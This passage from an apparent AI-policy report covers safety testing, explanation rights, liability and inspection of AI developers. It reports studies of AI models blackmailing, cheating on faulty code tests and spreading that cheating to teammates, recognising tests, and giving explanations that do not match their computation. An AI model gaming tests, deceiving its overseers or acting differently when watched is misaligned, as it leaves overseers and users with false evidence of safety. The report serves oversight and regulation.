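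The team first generated tens of thousands of scenarios resembling the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. The rate fell only to 15 per cent. The researchers then produced new answers to such scenarios under extra instructions about matters such as honesty and respect for rules, and deleted those instructions before training. The new answers tended to explain why the model was behaving well, and the rate fell to about 3 per cent. When the researchers roughly tripled this material to 85 million tokens, the rate fell to about 1 per cent.

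A quite different set of examples did as well with only 3 million tokens. In these conversations, the model advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma, rather than facing one itself. The quality of the advice mattered a good deal. When the team left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution better, the resulting model misbehaved 19 per cent of the time. In another experiment, texts about the constitution, combined with stories of well-behaved AIs, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

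The researchers also ran broader automated audits using situations unlike those in training. Training on scenarios that resembled the tests did not improve the audit results, whereas the model trained on advice did better. Training on similar scenarios also fell short when Anthropic used it on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, so a regulator who saw only that score would have thought the problem solved. But in unfamiliar situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training.

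Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models and do not know how well the methods work on larger ones. They do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training reward cheating. They also say their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action.

Other studies are more encouraging about generalisation. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, mixed a small amount of training in traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction into an otherwise ordinary training run at OpenAI. The resulting model outperformed one trained with the same amount of compute on 44 of 53 evaluations, including tests of deception and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading).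 Training on health conversations alone improved behaviour in other fields, and training without health or science examples still improved answers about health. Chance would be very unlikely to produce 44 wins out of 53, although many of the evaluations measure related things, and outperforming another model does not show that the remaining failure rate is low.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours. But all ten failures were well characterized and already had public tests, so the agents knew what to fix and could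 measure their progress.

In December 2026, Lindsey, of Anthropic, acknowledged that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which Anthropic published seven months earlier, because some training does carry over surprisingly well. But nobody can yet reliably predict which training will. Developers should therefore have to report what their safety training covered and how their models performed on tests that differ from that training.

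A model's behaviour can also change with its surroundings while its weights stay the same. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code to fool the test.

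Only 7 per cent of agents using one OpenAI model cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then gave teams a shared record of their members' work. Among agents who saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats only partly helped. An AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them went on to cheat. Warnings worked better. In one set-up, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after an honest agent had posted a warning, and 2 after a second warning.

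Even a harmless-looking instruction increased cheating. When agents were told in one sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. The sentence did not permit cheating, and someone writing a similar one for a real product would probably see no danger in it.

The effect depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem but did not carry over to the second, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results can't be used to estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work. But they show that testing one agent at a time can badly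 underestimate how much a team of agents will cheat.

### What a clean test can prove

Suppose the bank's assistant handles n test emails without making an unconfirmed payment. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

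(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures that rate would cause in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 per cent | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 1 million |
| 300,000 | 0.001 per cent | 10,000 |
| 3 billion | One in a billion | 1 |

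The true rate may be much lower than the limit, or even zero, but the tests do not show that. One failure in 3,000 tests raises the limit from 0.1 to about 0.16 per cent. If a developer fixes that failure and reports only a clean rerun on the same questions, the 0.1 per cent figure is no longer valid, because the developer has fitted the model to the test.

Large numbers of tests are affordable when software writes and grades them, but grading adds its own errors. If a model passes all n tests, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, rising to about 3.3/n if the grader misses one failure in ten. Tests that overlap are a bigger problem. A developer might produce 3,000 tests by rewording 30 situations a hundred times each. If the model handles every version of a situation in the same way, the developer has in effect run only 30 tests, and the failure rate could be almost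 10 per cent even if the model passes them all. Regulators should ask how many different situations a test set contains, as well as how many questions.

### Why the true rate may be higher

The 3/n limit applies to uses drawn from the same pool as the tests, and real uses differ. Suppose the bank tested only emails in English, and 1 per cent of its customers' emails are in other languages. If the assistant never fails in English but makes an unconfirmed payment in response to 5 per cent of the other emails, the overall failure rate is 0.05 per cent, or 500,000 failures in a billion uses. Testing another three million English emails would not reveal any of these failures.

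Tests also tend to be shorter and tidier than real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company used a new model internally and saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". The argument is convincing, though it also suits a company that wants to release models gradually and learn from what goes wrong. A legislator can accept it and still require that the early users be few, informed and closely monitored.

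Attackers search for inputs that make a model fail. If one input in 1,000 makes the assistant misbehave, even a fraudster who tries 1,000 at random has about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. The fraudster can then send it to every customer of the bank. An average failure rate measured on ordinary emails is therefore a poor guide to how the assistant will behave under attack. Testers who adapt their attacks to the model's answers provide more relevant evidence, but whether they break the model also depends on their time and skill.

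Finally, the model may recognise the tests. In the audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 described in the previous section, 43 per cent of transcripts showed strong internal signs of this. If the model recognised the same share of 3,000 clean tests, and behaved well in those only because it recognised them, just 1,710 would count as evidence. The upper limit on the failure rate would then rise from 0.1 to 0.18 per cent, and it would apply only to situations that the model cannot tell from real ones. The tests might provide no evidence about situations that the model treats as real because they contain no trace of a test.

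### What the laws ask for

The EU's Code of Practice has a chapter on safety and security for providers in the AI Act's upper tier. Each signatory writes a framework that sets out how it will assess severe risks and decide which are acceptable. It must assess four risks: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The signatory defines risk levels, usually by what a model can do, and states the safeguards each level requires.

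Before putting a model on the market, the provider normally has to send the European Commission's AI Office a report on it. The report has to justify the decision to go ahead, including the margin of safety, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The Code sets no maximum failure rate. A provider that has not signed the Code must show another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

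California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside assessors and protects the model's weights from theft. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment. The law prescribes these topics but lets the company choose the level of safety. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, so a clear promise is enforceable, and cautious lawyers will prefer vague ones. Developers may also weaken their frameworks if they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days.

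New York's amended RAISE Act takes much the same approach. The legislature's original version also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which SB 53 does not do. Bommasani and colleagues had advised California to "trust but verify", and recommended that independent parties check developers' safety claims. SB 53 requires developers to describe their use of such parties but does not require them to use any. Both states' laws concern catastrophes, so neither would require a developer to mention the bank's limit on payments.

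China's testing rules use fixed numbers. Under TC260's 2024 requirements, which the current national standard builds on, companies must compile three banks of questions and test their services on random samples from each.

| Questions | Minimum in the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90 per cent of answers acceptable |
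| Questions the service should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95 per cent refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5 per cent refused |

The third test is a good idea whatever one thinks of the content rules, because a chatbot could pass the second by refusing every question, or every question about politics. The bank of questions it must answer therefore has to include China's political system and history, as well as subjects such as health, age and gender.

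The samples are large enough to identify a poor model but not to distinguish between two similar ones. A service that refuses 93 per cent of the questions it should refuse has about a one in ten chance of passing the second test by luck. If the company kept drawing new samples, it would have a more than 50 per cent chance of passing within seven attempts, so an inspector should ask for the results of every attempt. Even without repeated attempts, the test allows one failure in twenty and, like China's checks on training data, gives every failure the same weight. The questions also concern what a chatbot writes, so a perfect score would be little evidence of how an agent that makes payments would behave.

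### Pass marks or a reasoned case

Fixed pass marks are easy to apply. A start-up can find out what it has to achieve, and an official without a doctorate in machine learning can check the result. Companies with the same score get the same treatment, and one that fails cannot persuade the regulator to pass it anyway.

But developers train towards any score that decides whether they may sell a product. Making the test questions public would encourage the same narrow improvement as the blackmail tests did in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and letting the company write the questions would make it even easier. A regulator can help prevent this by keeping its questions secret and replacing them regularly, but it still has to decide what to ask. Bommasani and colleagues noted that AI evaluation lacks a rigorous science, and a required score set in law may stay there long after researchers have abandoned the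 test.

The alternative is a safety case, in which the developer makes a claim about safety and supports it with argument and evidence. Britain made operators of offshore oil and gas installations submit such cases after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The method suits products that differ too much for one test to cover them all, and it makes the developer, who knows the product best, responsible for proving the claim.

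It also allows credit for protection outside the model. The bank could argue that 3,000 clean tests limit the assistant's failure rate to 0.1 per cent and that a monitoring program catches nine in ten unconfirmed payments, leaving at most 0.01 per cent. An assessor would ask whether the two fail together. If the same planted text causes both the assistant and the monitor to fail, the monitor adds no protection against that attack. The bank would do better to cite the line of code in its payment system, because an inspector can read it and it does not depend on the model. The bank would get no credit for that code under a test that scores only the model's answers.

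However, a safety case can turn into an exercise in persuasion. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI developer with a launch date has at least as strong a reason to assume its model is safe, and the regulator may have no one who can find the flaw in a 300-page argument. Assessors can spot a weak case by what it leaves out, such as failed tests, rival explanations or any result that would have changed the developer's mind. A regulator could also pay a separate team to write the case against release.

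Pass marks work best for common behaviour that people can define and count, such as refusing clear requests for dangerous help and answering harmless ones. The test questions should be secret, and the limits should be stricter for more serious failures. No practical number of tests can rule out rare and severe failures, so for these the regulator also needs an argument about why the failure is unlikely and what would contain it. The regulator should consider that argument only after the model passes the tests, because a complicated explanation should not excuse failures on simple questions.

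The Code's requirement to state when a justification would no longer hold is worth copying into the American laws. Suppose the bank's case rests on tests of one assistant working alone. If the bank later connects 256 assistants through a shared record of completed payments, Vaid's results give good reason to think the old failure rate no longer applies. If the case had named this condition in advance, the bank would have to test the whole group before switching it on.

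## Giving affected people reasons and redress

Suppose a plumber applies for a €12,000 car loan. The lender gives a language model her application form and a year of bank statements, and the model produces a summary that lists two missed payments. A loan officer reads the summary for two minutes and refuses the loan, because the lender turns down anyone with two missed payments in the past year. In fact the plumber missed only one. The other was a direct debit that her bank returned by mistake and paid the same afternoon.

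She wants to know why the lender refused her and whether the model made an error. If it did, she may also want compensation.

### Procedure, counterfactual and cause

A lender that uses a model to summarize an applicant's bank statements can explain from its own records what information it used, what the model did with that information and who made the decision. If the lender has kept the summary, anyone can check it for mistakes by comparing it with the statements, without looking inside the model.

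A counterfactual states what change to the application would have led to a different result, such as "with €500 more income a month, we would have approved the loan". The lender can find counterfactuals by changing the application and running the model on it repeatedly, since a model can produce a different summary each time. Suppose the lender runs the plumber's original application 200 times, and 180 of the summaries list two missed payments. It then removes the returned debit from the bank statements and runs the application another 200 times, and only 10 summaries list two missed payments. Under the lender's policy, the refusal rate would fall from about 90 to about 5 per cent, with a margin of error of three or four points on each figure.

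To find a counterfactual, meaning a change to the application that would have reversed a refusal, a lender must use the same model version, instructions and settings as on the day of the refusal. A lender that rents a model may lose access to that version when the developer replaces it. Lenders can also choose which counterfactual to report. If an applicant would have succeeded with either a higher income or an address in a richer district, the lender would much rather mention the income. A regulator could prevent this by listing in advance the changes that every lender must test.

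A causal account would explain how the model's computation led it to treat a returned debit as a missed payment. Interpretability methods can suggest which parts of the model were involved, but they leave too much unexplained for a lender to promise such an account.

### Asking the model for its reasons

The easiest way to get an explanation is to ask the model for one, but its answer, like its written reasoning, may not match the computation that produced the summary. Tran similarly complains that explanation software for older kinds of AI often supplies a plausible justification after the fact. Different explanation programs can even give contradictory reasons for the same output.

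Turpin and colleagues tested language models' explanations in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave two models multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote reasons for the choice. The researchers read 426 explanations supporting these biased answers, and only one mentioned the pattern.

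Newer models explain their answers more accurately, but not well enough for a lender to rely on their explanations. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers added hints to questions and examined cases where a hint had changed the answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in 25 per cent of these cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. These percentages cannot be applied to lending decisions, because developers have since replaced both models and the test used planted hints rather than financial records such as bank statements.

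Another Anthropic study from 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared a model's explanation with its internal activity. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated the rough size of the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When asked how it had done this, it said it had carried the one, as taught in school.

Models are also unreliable at giving counterfactuals, meaning changes to a case that would have altered their own prediction. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne et al., 2025) found that models tended to propose changes far larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest change that would work, they usually proposed one too small to alter the prediction. A loan applicant given such an answer might spend a year raising her income by €200 a month and be refused again. Lenders should therefore find counterfactuals by rerunning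 the model on altered cases, which takes minutes, and an inspector can check a stated counterfactual in the same way.

### The European right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, put their case and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

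The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what that information must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company, had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. Yet the score Dun & Bradstreet sent her suggested that her credit was very good. The company cited trade secrecy and told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

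The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The company could not satisfy this by sending her a complex formula or a description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible, and it could not use the system's complexity as an excuse. For a credit profile, the court thought it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. Palazzo (2025), in *The Right to Explanation of Automated Decisions under the GDPR*, reads this as accepting counterfactuals as a way to explain complex algorithms.

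The ruling is workable for language models because it requires a lender to describe a procedure and perhaps give a counterfactual, and a lender can do both. The harder requirement is that the procedure be the one "actually applied". A lender therefore cannot rely on an explanation it got by asking the model unless it has checked that explanation.

In the Austrian case, the false explanation was discovered because it was inconsistent with the refusal. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed a more systematic check, in which the company would also disclose the scores it had given other people in the six months before and after. If a company objects to releasing other people's data or its own trade secrets, it must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally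 refused access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

A loan officer made the final decision about the plumber, so the lender will say it was not "solely" automated. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held in December 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. It is less clear whether a written summary counts in the same way. The lender's records would help to show how much the officer contributed. If officers spend two minutes on each file and depart from what the summary implies in three of every 1,000 cases, their review is close to a formality.

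Even if Article 22 does not apply, the plumber can use the ordinary right of access to personal data. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that this right covers a credit profile a company has generated about someone. She can ask for the summary, see the second missed payment and have it corrected. A copy of the summary is more useful for finding factual errors than any description of the model's logic.

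### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 partly closes the gap left by the word "solely". It covers decisions that a company takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, such as one that assesses creditworthiness, even if a person makes the final decision. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the company must explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". To get an explanation, the affected person must consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

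The Act exempts some preparatory tasks, so the lender might argue that its model only prepares material for the officer. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and a summary that assesses someone's finances probably counts as profiling. An essay published by AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR. Article 86 does apply only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, but it could matter in the plumber's case.

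It is not clear whether she can use the right yet. The AI Act has applied generally since 2 August 2026. When the European Parliament and Council amended it in July, they postponed the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in another chapter, so on a literal reading it is already in force. However, the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which will not apply to uses such as lending until 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Until then, a lender can argue that no system is legally high-risk and that nobody can invoke Article 86, and the amendment does not settle the point.

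Many applicants may have to wait much longer. Under the amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the rules begin only if their design later changes significantly. A lender that installs its summariser in November 2027 and leaves the design unchanged could avoid Article 86 indefinitely. Replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change, but a series of small updates might not.

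Official guidance could resolve some of these doubts. In June, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported that joint guidelines on the GDPR and the AI Act might be final by the end of the year. BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, asks in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) for guidance that links the right to an explanation with the right to complain.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

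American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses an applicant to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet internal standards is not enough. The duty applies whether a person, a formula or a language model made the decision, so it does not matter whether the decision was solely automated.

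The official commentary on Regulation B describes ways to find the reasons behind a traditional credit score. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose those people average 28 points for income, 15 for time in their job and 22 for payment record, while the plumber has 24, 13 and 5. The gaps are 4, 2 and 17, so the lender should give her payment record as the main reason.

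A language model does not assign points to factors, so the lender cannot use this method on it. If the lender applies a written policy to the summary, the policy supplies the reason. If the officer follows a recommendation from the model, the lender would have to find the reasons by changing one factor at a time and rerunning the application. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, stated that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. The statement was only guidance, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Act and the regulation.

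An American notice can be very short. The commentary allows a lender to write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short, so an applicant may learn little about how to succeed next time. But if the plumber's notice gave "two missed payments" as the reason, she would know what to dispute, which she might not learn from three pages about the model. Applicants can also sue over a defective notice and recover their actual losses, legal costs and up to $10,000 in punitive damages, without proving anything about how the model works.

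### What the refused applicant can recover in Europe

The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), observes that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation. The plumber could claim under Article 82 of the GDPR, arguing that the lender used inaccurate data about her. She would have to prove a breach, a loss and a link between them, and the lender would then have to prove that it was not responsible.

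Good records would make it easy to prove that the error led to the refusal. The lender's policy was to refuse applicants with two missed payments, and she had one. If the lender had no written policy and the officer had used general judgement, the applicant would struggle to show that a correct summary would have got her the loan. If she otherwise qualified and borrowed elsewhere at 14 per cent instead of 8, the error cost her up to €720 in the first year. Few people would go to court over that sum alone, but a consumer group could bring a collective action if the same mistake affected thousands of applicants.

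European law already requires a lender to prove that it did not discriminate by sex or race once a claimant establishes facts that suggest it did. A test that changed only the names on 1,000 applications and produced very different results could provide those facts.

### Product liability and the problem of proof

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products even if they were not careless. It applies to products placed on the EU market from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless they are substantially modified, including by a software update.

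The plumber cannot use the directive because it does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, which are the most likely results of a wrong credit decision. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of non-professional data.

It could help someone injured by another product that uses the same model. For example, an app might set the dose on a diabetic patient's insulin pump from the patient's description of a meal, and the patient receives an overdose. In an ordinary claim, the patient must prove that the app was defective and that the defect caused the overdose. The company can answer that the patient described the meal badly, and that the app sets a safe dose when its engineers enter the same description.

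That answer is weaker than it sounds, because if the model gets this description wrong once in 2,000 attempts, 100 reruns have a 95 per cent chance of showing no error. The patient also cannot point to a faulty line of code, and the company holds the model, the test results and the logs.

Under the directive, software is a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. If a claimant makes a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. According to the preamble, this can include new documents compiled from existing records. The court can also require the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, so a company can't comply by handing over unlabelled numbers.

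A court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

A dose of 60 units instead of 6 would probably be an obvious malfunction, but a dose of 8 might not be. Once a court has found a defect, it presumes that the defect caused any damage typical of that kind of defect.

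A further presumption applies when the claimant faces excessive difficulties because of technical or scientific complexity. If the claimant then shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI works, or even why that makes the case harder. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Disclosure is limited to the evidence a company has. Under the preamble, a product that lacks legally required logging counts as breaking a safety rule, so it would be presumed defective. But the AI Act's logging rules for medical devices begin only in August 2028. Until then, unless another law requires logs, the maker of the insulin app may be better off in court if it keeps no logs.

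### Which company is liable

The patient can claim against both the app company and the model's developer if the model was a defective component that made the app defective. Each can be liable for the full amount, and neither can exclude its liability to the patient by contract. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as many model developers are, the patient can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. The developer has a defence if the fault lay in the app's design or in the app company's instructions. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

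Model developers will probably rely most on another defence, which protects manufacturers that prove the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. Opacity makes this less easy to prove than it may seem, because the test is the most advanced knowledge available and covers the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product. The European Union also states in the preamble that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour. It would be odd if a company could knowingly sell an unpredictable system and escape liability because it had not predicted a particular failure. Member states may remove this defence, within limits.

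Companies could also argue that a chatbot that tells a patient what dose to take supplies only information, which, according to the preamble, is not a product. That argument doesn't apply to the insulin app, because the app sets the dose itself. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's advice counts as information.

### The withdrawn directive and the American courts

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have done more for the plumber. It would have covered fault-based claims, including claims for financial loss or discrimination where national law allowed them. A claimant who proved that a company had breached a relevant duty could have had the court presume that the breach led to the AI's output, if that was reasonably likely. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

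In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Businesses had argued that the AI Act and the new product rules were enough. This is reasonable for injuries, but those rules leave most claims for financial loss to national law. In July 2025 a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee went further than the withdrawn proposal, recommending strict liability for high-risk systems so that claimants would not have to prove fault.

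In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. Claimants usually have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, and in many states they must also show that a safer design was feasible. They generally cannot recover purely financial losses through these claims. However, they can demand documents and question engineers under oath before trial, which reduces secrecy but does not make the model easier to understand.

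In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's claims proceed against Character.AI, whose chatbot she blamed for her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling. A claimant who sues over a missing age check or warning can use ordinary evidence of the app's design, and may not need to explain why the model produced a particular sentence.

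A federal judge in California ruled in 2024, in the hiring case Mobley v. Workday, that a software supplier could be liable for discrimination as the agent of the employers that used its screening tools. If courts applied the same reasoning to lending, someone refused credit might be able to sue the software supplier as well as the lender.

### Paying for harm the product did not cause

Developers object that presumptions will make them pay for accidents that would have happened anyway. Suppose, for example, that 100,000 patients use the insulin app and 50 of them have a serious overdose in a year, compared with 20 among 100,000 similar patients who set their own doses. The app is responsible for about 30 of the 50 cases, but nobody can tell which. For any one of those 50 patients, there is a 60 per cent chance that the app was the cause.

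If a court demands 90 per cent certainty, none of the 50 patients wins and the company pays nothing for the 30 overdoses it caused. If the court presumes a link whenever one is more likely than not, all 50 win €100,000 each, and the company pays €5 million for €3 million of harm. The objection is therefore correct that the company pays €2 million too much under the presumption, but under the ordinary rule it pays €3 million too little.

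Better evidence reduces the overpayment. If the company's logs show that the app set the right dose in 15 of the 20 cases the app did not cause, the company can rebut the presumption in those 15 and pay €3.5 million in total. A rebuttable presumption therefore gives companies a reason to keep logs, provided that the law does not let them benefit from having none. A legislature could instead make the company pay 60 per cent of every claim. The total would be right, but the 30 patients whom the app injured would each receive too little, and the other 20 would receive money for accidents the app did not cause.

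The case for a presumption is weaker against a company that never had the evidence. If a developer publishes a model's weights and an app company retrains the model and runs it on its own servers, only the app company has the logs. A presumption is fair against the app company, which can check what happened. The developer can only produce the version it released, so a court should want some evidence that the fault was already in that version before applying a presumption against the developer.

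## Checking developers' claims and enforcing the rules

The AI Act's most demanding duties depend largely on what developers report about themselves. European campaign groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, criticised this in an open letter to EU leaders. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

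### What inspectors can verify

How far inspectors can check a claim depends on the access they have.

| Access | A claim it can verify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The model refuses 99 per cent of requests for help with weapons | Whether training or a filter produced the refusals |
| Internal activity | The model shows few internal signs of recognising a test | Whether brief retraining would change its behaviour |
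| Weights | Retraining does not bring back knowledge the developer removed | What the corpus contained |
| Training records | Training took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Anything the developer kept out of the records |
| Staff | Nobody overruled the safety team before release | Anything employees don't know or won't tell |

Inspectors who can only query a model should use ordinary accounts, because a developer that recognised an inspector's account could give it a more cautious version of the model. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test.

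A developer can let inspectors study a model's internal activity without handing over the weights, by running their prompts and returning the activations and token probabilities. The inspectors then need to know that this data came from the model on sale. If the developer's software always gives identical results for the same input, as DeepSeek's does, the inspectors can send the same prompts to the public service with the same settings and check whether the answers match word for word.

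Inspectors who have a model's weights can round them or retrain the model, which is the best way to test whether unlearning worked. But they can't work out from the weights alone how much computing power the training took, because the formula C = 6ND requires the number of training tokens (D) as well as the number of parameters (N).

Inspectors need records to check how much computation a developer used to train a model. Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's upper threshold of 10²⁵. On chips that perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run would take 6.25 million chip-hours. If each chip draws one kilowatt, including its share of the cooling, the data centre would use 6.25 gigawatt-hours. An electricity bill for 9 gigawatt-hours would suggest a run of about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer might answer that the chips also did other work, which inspectors could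 check in the data centre's job logs. A developer could forge one record fairly easily, but would find it much harder to make the bills, the logs and the dates on saved copies of the model all match.

Interviews help inspectors learn what is missing from the records, such as an unreported failed test. They are also one of the few ways to check claims about data workers' pay or people's consent to the use of their data. Shen and colleagues think such checks may have to start with complaints from workers, suppliers or consumers who know a statement is false.

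### Protecting trade secrets and weights

Developers object that inspections expose trade secrets. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to keep source code and other secrets confidential and to request only what they strictly need. Inspectors can also limit exposure by asking narrow questions. For example, to check whether a developer respected an author's opt-out, they have to search the corpus for that author's pages, but they can do so without taking a copy away.

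The weights need stronger protection, because a thief who copies them has most of the product. A model with 400 billion two-byte weights takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. If five governments each kept a copy for testing, thieves would have five more targets. Inspectors can avoid this by running their tests on the developer's premises and taking away only the results. If the test computer can send out at most one gigabyte a day, smuggling out the weights that way would take more than two years.

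The drawback is that the developer controls the building and the machines, so inspectors should bring their own testing software and not reveal their questions until they arrive.

### The AI Office's powers

The European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Its powers, which began on 2 August 2026, increase in severity.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office request the documentation providers must keep and any other information needed to judge compliance. If that isn't enough, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself or through independent experts. It can request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. Article 92 does not explicitly mention weights, so a provider might dispute whether it has to give access to them. Some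 claims cannot be tested without that access.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider can offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make them binding.

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that refusing an information request is itself punishable. The same maximum applies to breaking the rules, giving misleading answers and denying access to a model. This is sensible, because a guilty company would hide evidence if the fine for hiding it were lower than the fine for the offence.

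Withdrawing from the EU market can cost a company far more than a fine. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, a quarter of it earned in the EU, would lose nearly €14 million in sales each day it stayed out. After 44 days, its lost sales would exceed the maximum fine of €600 million.

### The first requests and what followed

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models in the Act's upper tier received extra questions.

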